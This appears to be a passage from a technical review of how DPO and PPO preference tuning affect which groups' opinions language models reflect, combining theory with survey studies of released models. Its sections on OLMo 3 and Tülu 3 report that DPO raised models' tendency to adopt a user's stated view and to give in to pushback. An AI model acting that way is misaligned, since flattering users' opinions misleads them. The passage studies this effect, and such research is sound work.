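Only the top left cell reproduces the vote. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the annotators' shares to a power between 10 and 100. If the model starts with both answers equally likely, an 80–20 split among annotators becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001% at $\beta = 0.1$, and even a 51–49 split becomes 98% to 2% at $\beta = 0.01$.

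The starting model can also outweigh the vote. At $\beta = 0.1$, answer A, with 60% of the vote, ends up with more than half the probability if it starts at 10%, but only 37% if it starts at 1%. It has to start at about 1.7% to reach half. At $\beta = 0.01$ the starting model hardly matters in this example, so lowering $\beta$ magnifies the majority and also weakens the starting model's influence.

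The majority here is a majority of the annotators' choices, which may differ from the public's. Suppose 60% of the annotators are Democrats, 80% of whom choose A, and the rest are Republicans, 30% of whom choose A. A again gets 60% of the vote. On OpinionQA's measure, a model that matched the vote would score 0.80 with Democrats and 0.70 with Republicans. The tuned model at $\beta = 0.1$, starting from an even split, scores 0.82 with Democrats and 0.32 with Republicans, so magnifying the majority barely changes the Democratic score but more than halves the Republican one.

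With more than two answers, the formula uses the share of people who like each answer best, if one set of scores can fit all the comparisons. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the model starts with equal probability on each answer and $\beta = 0.1$, the minimum wage would get over 99.99% of the probability, although 45% of people prefer something else.

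Real answers are long texts, so a model can word the same stance in many ways. If every wording of a stance earns the same reward, the formula also holds for whole stances, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the total probability of all the stance's wordings.

Slocum and colleagues trace the magnification to the penalty, which both keeps the model close to the reference model and keeps its answers varied. Their alternative, soft preference learning, gives variety its own weight, $\alpha$. The optimum becomes $\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p(y)^{1/\alpha}$, so setting $\alpha = 1$ restores the proportions of the vote, apart from any pull from the reference model. In their tests on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, settings between ordinary DPO and full proportionality worked best.

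One reason they suggest for magnifying the majority is that it helps remove noise. Annotators disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset they used, and much of this was probably error. Political disagreement is not noise, but the Bradley-Terry formula treats the two alike.

### When the starting model decides

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, had already studied how the reference model affects the same optimum. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training against a reward model with PPO.) If the reference model gives one of two answers zero probability, multiplying by the reward term leaves it at zero, however many annotators prefer it. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. They show that a reward model that represents human preferences perfectly would not prevent it, nor would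 replacing the Kullback-Leibler penalty with another from the same broad family.

Xiao and colleagues sampled two answers to each prompt from Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B to see how close real models come to this extreme. The reference models very often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward models' preferences were much more evenly spread. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, because each extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1, so the longer of two texts tends to be far less probable. But two answers with the same opinion and different lengths would then look just as lopsided, so these results do not show how often an opinion collapses.

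They also trained both models with PPO, using either the standard penalty or a replacement that rewards varied answers. They measured how far each tuned model's preferences diverged from the reward model's, where 0 is a perfect match. The replacement reduced the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. They ran no DPO experiment, but preference collapse is a property of the optimum that PPO and DPO share, so the theoretical result applies equally to both.

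Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that a poor starting model does separate the methods. They state that the two are equivalent only if, for every preference pair,

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)} > -\frac{r(y_c) - r(y_r)}{\beta}$$

The reference model can give the rejected answer a higher probability, as long as the reward is large enough to make up the difference. In the immigration example at $\beta = 0.1$, the right-hand side is −4.05. If the reference model gives the majority's answer a 10% probability, the left-hand side is −2.20 and the condition holds. At 1%, the left-hand side is −4.60 and the condition fails, so the majority's answer ends up below 50%.

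When the condition fails, PPO's optimum still favours the rejected answer. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO's loss has no such optimum, because it keeps falling as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. But DPO can also stall before the chosen answer becomes the more likely one, because its updates shrink as the model improves on the reference model. If the reference model's log-ratio is −47 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the weight on the pair falls from 0.5 at the start to less than 0.01 by the time the two answers are equally likely. The model can get stuck before that point, still preferring the rejected answer even though its loss has fallen a long way.

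Such log-ratios are not unusual. For Llama 3 8B Instruct at $\beta = 0.1$, Yang and colleagues found that the reference model's log-ratios had a standard deviation of 46.7, while the reward term averaged 0.20. The condition failed for 45.5% of the pairs. These are again ratios between whole texts, so differences in length and phrasing probably explain many of the failures.

The proof that the optima differ counts only the label in favour of the preferred answer, so the claim is weaker than it sounds. If 60% of the labels for a pair favour A and 40% favour B, DPO's loss does have a minimum. For a model that starts by giving A a 1% probability, that minimum gives A 37%, the same as PPO. With enough labels in both directions, the two methods agree even when the condition fails. The result is more useful as a warning about datasets with one label per pair and about slow learning from a bad start.

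Yang and colleagues' experiments support the second warning. They deliberately worsened the starting model by training it on rejected answers, then compared DPO with their own variant, which adds a margin to the loss. The variant's win rate on a general chat benchmark was 8 to 12 percentage points higher than DPO's. They did not run PPO, so it is unclear whether PPO would have done any better.

### How real training departs from the ideal

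Preference datasets often have only one label for each pair, so a 60–40 split appears only across many prompts and wordings, and the model has to generalise to recover it. A model that memorises the pairs instead treats each label as unanimous. For any $\beta$, DPO's loss on such a pair has no minimum and keeps falling as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the other. Yang and colleagues cite work by Fisch and colleagues in which DPO's implicit rewards grew towards infinity, often leaving even the preferred answers with almost no probability.

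A reward model can memorise pairs too, but its scores are fixed once its training ends, so PPO has a finite target. At $\beta = 0.1$, a score gap of 2 between two answers shifts their log-odds by 20 at the optimum. This is a reason to expect more sharpening from DPO than from PPO, especially when developers train on the same data several times.

DPO and PPO can also differ because of answers that no annotator compared. Suppose the reference model divides its probability equally among A, B and a neutral answer C, and annotators compared only A with B. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's loss is lowest when A is about 58 times as probable as B, whether C's probability is 1% or 99%. In practice, C's probability depends on how training on A and B changes the probabilities of other texts.

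Under PPO, if the reward model scores A at 0.405 and B at 0, C's final share is 11% when it scores 0.2 and 87% when it scores 0.6. A small error in the reward model could therefore determine whether the tuned model takes sides. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats training beyond what the preference data cover as the central risk for both methods, but the source of the error differs between them.

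An explicit reward model may at least generalise better than DPO's implicit reward. Yang and colleagues cite a finding by Lin and colleagues that the implicit reward generalises markedly worse when the test data differ from the training data. They also cite Im and Li, who studied the gaps that appear when the reward model and the language model differ in what they can represent. Better generalisation makes a reward model predict its annotators' preferences more accurately, but those annotators may still be unrepresentative.

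Developers also rarely train to the optimum. If the model starts at 50% and $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of A rises towards 98% and passes 60% on the way, so a run that happened to stop there would match the vote. If the model starts at 1%, the probability never exceeds 37%. Xiao and colleagues regard early stopping as a partial remedy because it doesn't change the target.

PPO and DPO may also approach their shared optimum at different speeds. If the model gives answer A 1% of the time and PPO samples four answers per prompt, about 96% of prompts produce no example of A for PPO to reinforce, whereas DPO trains on A whenever the dataset contains it. After a short run, a PPO model might therefore remain closer to its starting opinions than a DPO model.

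Comparing DPO and PPO at the same value of $\beta$ can also mislead. PPO's optimum depends on the reward divided by $\beta$, so halving all the reward model's scores has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. DPO has no separate scores to rescale. It is safer to compare models that have moved equally far from the reference model.

Finally, the Bradley-Terry formula may describe people's choices poorly. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, analyses votes that follow the formula except for a fraction $\gamma$ of arbitrary noise. DPO then loses an amount of reward at least proportional to $\gamma$, while training with a reward model loses at most an amount proportional to $\gamma^2$. Guo infers a $\gamma$ of roughly 0.1 from studies of annotator disagreement, which gives 0.1 for DPO and 0.01 for training with a reward model, each multiplied by an unknown constant.

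Guo's simulations show the same pattern. Without noise, RLHF and DPO received nearly identical rewards. With $\gamma$ at 0.1 and the largest reward model, RLHF received 0.886 and DPO 0.824. With the smallest reward model, the gap was narrower, with RLHF at 0.831 and DPO at 0.817.

Of these theoretical results, only this one clearly favours one method, and it relies on the strong assumption that an almost perfectly accurate reward model is available. Standard reward models fit the same Bradley-Terry formula to the same noisy votes as DPO, so with unlimited data they would pick up the same error. Guo also treats disagreement as noise around one true reward, but no such reward exists for two groups with opposing views on immigration. The simulations did not measure which group's opinions the model reflected.

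### When the majority loses

In the cases so far, the majority of annotators lost only when the starting model favored other answers. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) found in *RLHF and IIA* that the majority can also lose because of how annotators vote. IIA, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the assumption that adding a third option does not change the odds between the first two. The Bradley-Terry formula and its extension to longer lists both rely on this assumption.

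When two options say nearly the same thing, the tuned model can favour an answer that most annotators disagree with. Suppose annotators choose their favourite from three answers, two of which support immigration in different words while the third opposes it. The 60% who support immigration split their votes evenly, so each supporting answer gets 30%. The opposing answer gets 40%, and therefore the highest score. If the model starts with equal probability on all three answers and $\beta = 0.1$, tuning would raise the opposing answer's probability to 90%.

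Xu and colleagues simulated disagreement between a 60% majority and a 40% minority, in which each person cared only whether a message came from their own side. The starting model produced the majority's kind of message 80% of the time. When each person chose between two messages, both DPO and reward-based training produced models that almost always gave the majority's kind. When each person chose from a larger set, both methods produced models that almost always gave the minority's kind.

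They also derived when the reversal happens. If the starting model produces a fraction $\zeta$ of messages for one side and each person chooses from $k$ of them, that side loses when its share of the population is below

$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^k}{1 - \zeta^k - (1-\zeta)^k}$$

When people compare pairs of responses, the share a group must exceed for its opinion to win is always 50%, so the majority wins. When they choose from sets of four and the starting model gives the majority's opinion 80% of the time, the threshold is 66%, so a 60% majority loses. The more the starting model favours the majority's opinion, the more the majority's votes are split among responses that express it.

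A further test used real text but only a reward model. Simulated annotators preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs learned this preference, but when each set contained three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, the reward model favoured GPT-3.5.

The simulations and proofs show the same failure in DPO and reward-based training. Standard datasets of pairs avoid this failure, but datasets whose pairs come from larger sets of answers may not. If a developer asks for the best of the three immigration answers and pairs the winner with a randomly chosen loser, the opposing answer would win 57% of its pairings with either supporting answer.

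Aiming for proportional representation does not remove the problem. Xu and colleagues tested inclusive learning, which uses the model's log-probabilities as scores and is designed to match the vote. With ten possible messages on each side, it gave the majority's messages 60% of the probability, as intended. With ten on the majority's side and 100 on the minority's, their formula gives the majority only 13%, because the method matches the vote within each pair of messages, one from each side, and the minority has more messages.

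### What votes leave out

Votes also carry little information about how much people care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. Users choose between two answers by the Bradley-Terry formula, with their utilities multiplied by a sharpness $\kappa$ (unrelated to the penalty $\beta$). At $\kappa = 5$, a user with a utility of 1 for A and 0 for B picks A 99% of the time.

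Suppose, for example, that 30% of users have a utility of 1 for A and 0 for B, and the other 70% have 0.2 for B and 0 for A. Average utility is 0.30 for A and 0.14 for B. But the second group picks B 73% of the time, so B wins 51% of comparisons overall. At $\beta = 0.01$ and starting from equal probabilities, the tuned model would give B more than 99% of the probability, although A's average utility is more than twice as high.

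Gölz and colleagues call this loss distortion: the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the tuned model delivers, in the worst case. Some of it is unavoidable. If each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

which is about 2.5 at $\kappa = 5$. One method achieves this limit. Nash learning from human feedback does not score answers separately but looks for a model whose answers hold their own in head-to-head votes against those of any other permitted model.

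RLHF has higher distortion than Nash learning. Without a limit on how far the model may move from the reference model, RLHF's distortion grows at least linearly in $\kappa$, about twice as fast as Nash learning's, and at most quadratically. With such a limit, it can grow exponentially. It can be infinite if the two answers in each pair of the dataset are not drawn independently.

The exponential case needs three possible answers, A, B and C. Most users love C, mildly like A and get nothing from B, which only a tiny minority loves. Nearly all the comparisons in the dataset involve C, so the scores of A and B depend on how often each beats C. B does so slightly more often because of that minority, so it scores higher than A. If the reference model almost never produces C and the tuned model must stay close to it, the tuned model can only favor A or B. It favors B, and so reflects the tiny minority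 rather than the majority or a compromise.

This result requires a dataset whose answers differ greatly from those the starting model would write. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get when the starting model wrote the answers itself. Whether the answers came from the starting model matters for developers who reuse preference data collected from other models.

This analysis assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can learn any distribution, and under those assumptions DPO is equivalent to RLHF. The bounds therefore count against both methods and give no reason to prefer either. They also concern utility averaged over all users, so even a method with low distortion could serve one demographic group badly.

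### Predictions for experiments

If the shared optimum is a good guide, a group with 60% of the votes should end up with far more than 60% of the model's answers under either method, and a smaller $\beta$ should increase the excess. Liu and colleagues' controlled mixtures of group opinions allow a test of this with DPO and GRPO. The size of the excess depends on the reward. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and $\beta = 0.1$, a rule that gives a reward of 1 for matching a randomly drawn annotator's choice and 0 otherwise would turn a 60–40 split into 88–12 at the optimum of PPO's objective, compared with 98–2 for a learned Bradley-Terry reward.

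Opinions that the starting model rarely expresses should be hard to teach. PPO can reinforce an answer only after sampling it. If this matters in practice, PPO should stay closer to the starting opinions than DPO does in runs of ordinary length. Bhatia and colleagues ran PPO, DPO and SimPO on the same preference pairs, so their results are relevant to this prediction. SimPO is the hardest of the three to predict because it drops the reference model, which the derivation linking DPO to PPO depends on.

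DPO should also concentrate probability on fewer answers than PPO does when each pair has one label, and the difference should shrink if several annotators label every pair. If neutral answers are missing from the dataset, PPO should make them more or less likely depending on the reward model's scores, while DPO could either raise or lower their probability.

DPO and PPO should produce models that are closest to the same group if both runs use the same starting model and votes and move equally far from the reference model. If the ranking of groups changes between methods, researchers could look for the cause by reducing one departure from the ideal conditions at a time, for instance by adding labels to each pair or by switching from ordinary to online DPO.

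## Surveys of released models trained with PPO or DPO

Researchers have put survey questions to dozens of public models tuned with PPO or DPO. Developers didn't build these models for controlled comparison, so any two usually differ in more than the algorithm. But the base version of a model is often public too, and a few developers release a checkpoint (a saved copy) after each stage of training. Comparing these versions shows at which stage a model's answers changed and sometimes which groups' opinions they moved towards.

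### The first OpinionQA results

The best-known study, by Santurkar and colleagues in 2023, compared four base models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with five models that these companies had tuned on human feedback. The base models' opinions were closest to those of moderates and people on lower incomes, while the tuned models' opinions generally moved towards those of liberal, educated and wealthy people.

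However, "human feedback" covered more than one method. According to OpenAI's documentation at the time, OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with PPO, but trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning on answers that people had written and model outputs that people had given the top score. The table gives the OpinionQA representativeness scores for these three models and the base model davinci.

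| Model | Tuning | Score with conservatives | Score with liberals | Liberal lead | Closest of five ideological groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | none | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.001 | moderate |
| text-davinci-001 | SFT | 0.707 | 0.715 | 0.008 | moderate |
| text-davinci-002 | SFT | 0.748 | 0.767 | 0.019 | liberal |
| text-davinci-003 | PPO | 0.683 | 0.721 | 0.038 | liberal |

Liberals were already the closest group for text-davinci-002, so the shift didn't require PPO. The liberal lead then doubled in text-davinci-003, but PPO isn't necessarily the reason, because sharpening alone can double a lead. Suppose 60% of liberals and 40% of conservatives answer yes to a question. A model that says yes 55% of the time has a liberal lead of 0.10, while one that always says yes has a lead of 0.20. text-davinci-003 was very sharp; for example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

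Some tuned models moved much less. OpenAI's small base model ada was closer to conservatives than to liberals by 0.012, and its tuned version was closer to conservatives by 0.011. AI21's j1-grande was closer to conservatives by 0.014 before tuning and closer to liberals by 0.008 afterward, but moderates remained the closest group. The lean also varied by topic. On religion, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 gave conservative answers.

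These results are therefore good evidence that tuning can change which group a model resembles most. They are weak evidence about PPO, because only one of the models was trained with it, and they don't cover DPO, which did not yet exist.

### Four chat models and seven countries

The closest thing to a direct comparison of released PPO and DPO models is *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024). Ryan, Held and Yang studied four chat models with about 7 billion parameters each, classifying Llama 2 Chat and Starling as PPO models and Tülu 2 and Zephyr as DPO models. They also tested the base models for these four, Llama 2 and Mistral, and the three intermediate SFT models that were public.

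Ryan and colleagues chose one country with many GlobalOpinionQA answers from each of seven regions: the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. They kept only the 245 questions that all seven had answered, so that every country was scored on the same questions. They ended each prompt with the start of a reply ("If I had to select one of the options, my answer would be") and used the Jensen-Shannon score to compare the model's probabilities for the options with each country's answers.

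They then subtracted each country's score from the US score. A positive result, which can be called the US lead, means that the model is closer to American opinion than to that country's. These are the figures for Llama 2, in percentage points:

| Compared with | US lead, base model | US lead, Llama 2 Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 | +4.2 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 | +1.7 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 | +6.0 |

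The US lead over Germany and Australia did not change significantly. Ryan and colleagues give exact numbers only for Llama 2 and plot the other models, but they report similar trends for all of them. Every base model was closer to Nigerian than to American opinion, and every chat model was closer to American opinion, so the PPO and DPO models shifted in the same direction.

A few topics on which countries differ sharply can produce a shift of 4 points. When asked whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable, 86% of respondents in Jordan called it unacceptable, compared with 16% in the United States, where 47% said it was not a moral issue. A model that always answers "unacceptable" would score 0.18 with the United States and 0.71 with Jordan. If it switched to "not a moral issue", it would score 0.42 and 0.14. The US lead on this question would rise by 0.81, which adds 0.33 points to the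 average over 245 questions. About 13 such switches would account for the whole change relative to Jordan, though Llama 2's answers probably changed by smaller amounts on many more questions.

Part of the shift could also come from changes in how concentrated the models' answers are, rather than in which answers they favour. A model that spread its probability evenly over the four options of the alcohol question would score 0.69 with the United States and 0.45 with Jordan, because Jordanians agree with each other more. Ryan and colleagues did not adjust their scores for concentration.

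### Why the four models cannot isolate the algorithm

The models' training differed in nearly every respect, as Ryan and colleagues' overview of it shows:

| Model | Algorithm | Base model | SFT data | Preference data | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | PPO | Llama 2 | Meta's own, unpublished | Meta's own, unpublished | people |
| Tülu 2 | DPO | Llama 2 | a broad mixture, including Flan, Open Assistant and ShareGPT | UltraFeedback | GPT-4 |
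| Starling | PPO | Mistral | the OpenChat 3.5 mixture, including ShareGPT and Open-Orca | Nectar | GPT-4 |
| Zephyr | DPO | Mistral | UltraChat | UltraFeedback | GPT-4 |

No two models in the table differ only in whether they were trained with PPO or DPO. Llama 2 Chat and Tülu 2 share a base model, but people judged the answers for Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4 judged them for Tülu 2. Starling and Zephyr are a closer match because they share both a base model and a judge, but their SFT and preference data differ. If Starling had moved further towards US opinion than Zephyr, the cause could have been the algorithm, the SFT data or the preference data.

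PPO's share of the shift in Llama 2 Chat is unknown because Meta did not release the model after SFT but before PPO. The table of US leads therefore shows the combined effect of both stages. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they could not test individual changes to the training procedure because they worked with released checkpoints.

An extra test in their appendix suggests that SFT may be enough to cause the shift. They ran the same survey on two models from Chinese companies: Alibaba's Qwen1.5 Chat, tuned with PPO, and 01.AI's Yi Chat, which had only been through SFT. In most comparisons, both models remained closer to American opinion than to that of Jordan, China or Nigeria. The gap widened for Yi, even though it had no preference tuning. Tuning by a Chinese company also did not bring Yi closer to Chinese opinion relative to American opinion.

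Ryan and colleagues found a similar difference between the effects of SFT and preference tuning on another task. They gave the models transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word and the other guesses it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. SFT on UltraChat raised the Mistral model's accuracy by 29 percentage points for American speakers, 20 for Nigerian speakers and 15 for Indian speakers. Preference tuning had a far smaller effect, whether with DPO in Zephyr or PPO in Starling. The task tests word guessing rather than opinions, but here too a large gap between populations appeared before PPO or DPO began.

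### Differences between models tuned the same way

Another way to judge how much the algorithm matters is to check whether models tuned with the same one resemble each other. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) ranked 20 chat models from least to most politically slanted by combining four measures: how often a model used phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, the lean of its policy recommendations, its tone towards 290 public figures, and its results on three political orientation tests. All 20 leaned left overall. The base models he tested also leaned left, but less than any of the chat models.

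Llama 2 7B Chat, the PPO model in Ryan and colleagues' study, ranked 4th, and the DPO model Zephyr ranked 5th. Models tuned with the same method were often much further apart. The three sizes of Llama 2 Chat ranked 4th, 9th and 11th. Mistral's chat version of its Mixtral model ranked 7th and Nous Research's version ranked 18th, although both developers had used DPO on the same base model. The most likely reason is that the two versions were trained on different data.

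A ranking doesn't show the size of the gaps between models, and Rozado warns that other measures might produce a different order. Still, if DPO pushed models strongly towards one political position, two DPO versions of Mixtral should not end up 11 places apart in a ranking of 20.

### OLMo 2 after each stage of training

Open training pipelines let researchers hold the base model constant and follow its answers from one stage to the next. Kambhatla and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, using questions from OpinionQA, the World Values Survey and the Wellcome Global Monitor, an international survey about science and health. Their alignment score is OpinionQA's measure as a percentage, averaged over all demographic groups in each survey. They collected answers by asking the model for percentages, sampling the same question five times, or asking it in five paraphrases.

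| Survey and method | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Global Monitor, stated percentages | 82.2 | 68.6 | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| World Values Survey, stated percentages | 84.5 | 87.2 | 89.1 | 86.6 |
| OpinionQA, stated percentages | 82.1 | 68.7 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| OpinionQA, repeated sampling | 82.6 | 79.4 | 81.5 | 72.3 |
| OpinionQA, paraphrases | 85.0 | 78.8 | 79.3 | 72.6 |

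On OpinionQA, DPO changed the score less than either of the other two training stages, regardless of how the answers were collected. It raised the score by 0.5 to 2.1 points, after SFT had lowered it by 3.2 to 13.4. DPO lowered the score on the health survey by 4.7 points and raised it on the World Values Survey by 1.9. The table therefore gives no evidence that DPO generally moves a model away from the public's opinions.

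The final stage, which used PPO, lowered all five scores by up to 9.2 points. It rewarded only checkable answers, so the drop shows that survey scores can change substantially even when training rewards no opinions. The last two columns don't compare DPO with PPO, because the final stage used this different reward and started from the DPO model. The checkpoints can be used to compare DPO with the SFT model that preceded it.

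Most of that change seems to come from how the model spreads its probability across answers. When Kambhatla and colleagues adjusted the stated percentages with a regression fitted to human answers, the four OpinionQA scores ranged from 79.9 to 82.8, and the gap between the best and worst stages shrank from 16.7 points to 2.9.

Scores are broken down by group for the final model but not for the intermediate checkpoints. Judged by the percentages it stated, the final model was slightly closer to Republicans (64.7) than to Democrats (62.5), the opposite of text-davinci-003. World regions differed much more on the health survey, where Central Asia scored 75.5 and Central Africa scored 38.0. After the adjustment, they scored 79.9 and 79.0. Each demographic group had only four to six examples, so these figures are too uncertain to rank groups with similar scores.

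*2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that the DPO data included answers sampled from earlier SFT versions of the model, so OLMo 2's DPO was closer to PPO's fresh sampling than DPO on another model's answers would be. The developers also found that some SFT examples encouraged replies beginning "As an AI language model". They removed these examples when training the 1- and 32-billion-parameter versions, but not the 7-billion version that Kambhatla and colleagues surveyed. This difference could easily affect how a model responds to opinion questions.

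### Political content in the tuning data

OLMo 3's training data is public, so researchers can check whether its preference data had a political slant that the model could have learned. Ceron and colleagues classified documents sampled from the training data as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.77 to 1 in the main pretraining dataset, 6.28 to 1 in the SFT data and 4.46 to 1 in the DPO data. Only 2 to 3% of the documents in the SFT and DPO data leaned either way, compared with 6% in the pretraining data.

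The ratio is harder to interpret for DPO than for SFT. An excess of left-leaning examples in SFT plausibly pulls the model left. But if the chosen and rejected answers in a DPO pair lean left to the same degree, the pair does not favor a shift in either direction.

Ceron and colleagues asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting advice websites. They grouped the statements into eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, and collected 2,160 answers to each statement under different wordings. OLMo 3 took the same side on each issue at every checkpoint, from the base model to the final one, and later training changed only the strength of its stances. DPO did not reverse any of them, even though its data differed significantly from the pretraining data in the strength of its stance on three issues: social welfare, a liberal society, and law and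 order.

An earlier study, *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), found no significant link between the first OLMo model's political leanings and its tuning data. It compared the model's views on 32 US Supreme Court cases with relevant documents in the data. But the preference dataset, UltraFeedback, contained such documents for only 10 of the cases, which left little chance of detecting a correlation. The result is more useful as a sign of how rarely ordinary preference data covers specific political disputes.

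### What DPO changed in OLMo 3 and Tülu 3

If preference data contains so little politics, DPO may affect opinions mainly through general behaviors, such as how often a model repeats one answer or gives in to the user. Several studies from 2026 tracked these behaviors across the stages of open training pipelines.

In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) gave the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 about 4,400 prompts, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", and sampled 30 answers to each. They counted a prompt as biased if the same answer came up more than 65% of the time. The share of biased prompts was 17.8% in the base model, 35.8% after SFT, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after the final stage. DPO therefore made the model more repetitive, as the theory predicts, but SFT had a larger effect, and the final stage increased repetition further.

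Vo and colleagues then put each request into 30 everyday scenarios, such as asking which butterfly should go on a birthday invitation. Answers that persisted across these rewordings rose only slightly, from 9.8% of prompts in the base model to 12.6% in the final one, while answers that depended on the wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Choosing a butterfly is different from holding a political opinion, but if opinions behave similarly, a survey that uses a single wording would overstate how much tuning had changed a model's stable opinions.

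DPO can also make a model's answers depend more on the opinions of the person asking. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) measured how much more often models agreed with a view when the user had already expressed it. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1, this gap rose from 19 to 42 points at the DPO stage, the sharpest rise in any of the pipelines tested. OpinionQA's default prompts don't reveal what the user thinks, so its scores would not reflect this effect. Two models with the same score could still differ greatly in how readily they adopt a conservative or liberal user's opinions.

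Models' opinions are hard to measure reliably. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 on material including a political typology quiz, and traced one apparent asymmetry in the final models to the letters labelling the answer options.

### The same algorithm with different data

A change at the DPO stage can come from the preference labels rather than the algorithm. Blank and colleagues showed this by retraining OLMo 3, whose DPO stage had made it more likely to give in to pushback. After DPO on only the pairs in which a large Qwen model's answer was chosen over a small one's, the model gave in 35% of the time, compared with 12% after SFT. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were chosen, the rate fell to 0.6%. The algorithm, prompts and answers were the same in both runs.

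Tülu 3, another open model with the same order of training stages, gave similar results. Its official DPO stage slightly reduced the tendency to give in. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers in its preference data with ones from the two Qwen models, DPO more than doubled that tendency. They found that the ratio between the two teacher models' own rates of giving in predicted the student's rate well. If political leanings are passed on in the same way, a DPO model's opinions would depend on the difference between the models that wrote the chosen and rejected answers, even in pairs unrelated to politics.

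The training objective mattered in one respect, which was whether it contrasted chosen answers with rejected ones. SFT on only the chosen answers produced less than half of DPO's increase, so the model must have learned much of the habit from this contrast. Six other methods that use it, including SimPO, had at least as large an effect as DPO. PPO was not among them. Its reward model also learns from pairs of answers, so PPO might pass on the same habit, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

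A study of a different preference also points to the data. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) gave models a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a harmless and a harmful task. The message stopped just before the result, and the models predicted the next word. A model with no preference between the tasks would, on average, give heads and tails equal probability, whichever task each stood for. Nguyen used 400 versions of the message to cancel out any preference for a particular word or for the task mentioned first.

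A clear bias towards the harmless outcome appeared at the DPO stage in OLMo 3.1 Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model tuned for conversation. The bias never appeared in OLMo 3 Think, a reasoning version of the same size that also went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The DPO preference pairs for Instruct compared chat responses, while those for Think contrasted a strong and a weak model's answers to reasoning problems. Nguyen concludes that preference data about an assistant's conduct created the bias, not DPO itself.

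None of these pipelines includes a version of the model trained on the same preferences with PPO. *Represented but misread* (2026), which also follows models through post-training, includes Apertus 1.5, whose developers used an unusual order of stages: SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO. They released a checkpoint after each stage. Surveying these checkpoints could show whether the order matters, but it would be a fair comparison of the methods only if both stages used the same preferences.

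### What tuning leaves inside the model

A model's survey answers can change even when its internal representations change little. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) examined the internal representations of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 before and after Meta tuned it with SFT and DPO, but not PPO.

Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the tuned model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. She then gave the base and tuned models 84 unfinished sentences, mostly about politics or history, and scored each sentence along this direction. The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, and the tuned model's only from −0.01 to 0.39.

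Given the words "The ACLU fights for", the base model continued as if it were the civil liberties organisation, writing about "our" work. The tuned model described the organisation and listed the issues it works on. For political sentences in general, the tuned model tended to set out several perspectives without choosing one.

Yet the tuned model still had the partisan direction. In earlier work, pushing the tuned model's activity along this direction made its text more partisan and sometimes reversed its stance. Tam also isolated narrower features, such as one that responded to attacks on Biden. Strengthening these features made the base model's text partisan but left the tuned model's text balanced. She concludes that tuning disconnects partisan knowledge from the output without removing it.

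The evidence that partisan structure survived tuning is stronger than the evidence that tuning disconnected it completely, since pushing along the full direction still affected the tuned model. It is less clear how much tuning changed the structure itself, because Tam found the direction in the tuned model and then applied it to the base model, where the scores may not measure partisanship in the same way. Even in the tuned model, the scores do not measure opinion directly. They averaged 0.17, on the Republican side, although the text showed no such lean. Much of the individual features' contribution to this average came from one feature that responded to formal, list-like writing, which was more common in the Republican tweets.

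Tam suggests that many earlier studies may have found a left lean because they forced models to choose between fixed answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because Rozado also found a left lean in free text, including in two Llama 3 chat models. However, his prompts asked for policy recommendations and comments on politicians, and it is harder to stay neutral in those than when completing a sentence. A tuned model may therefore appear balanced or left-leaning depending on whether the task requires it to take a position.

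Tam notes that a model tuned with PPO might behave differently. Llama 2 would suit the same analysis, since its base and PPO-tuned chat versions are both public.

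## Whose opinions reward models favour, and whether the trained model inherits them

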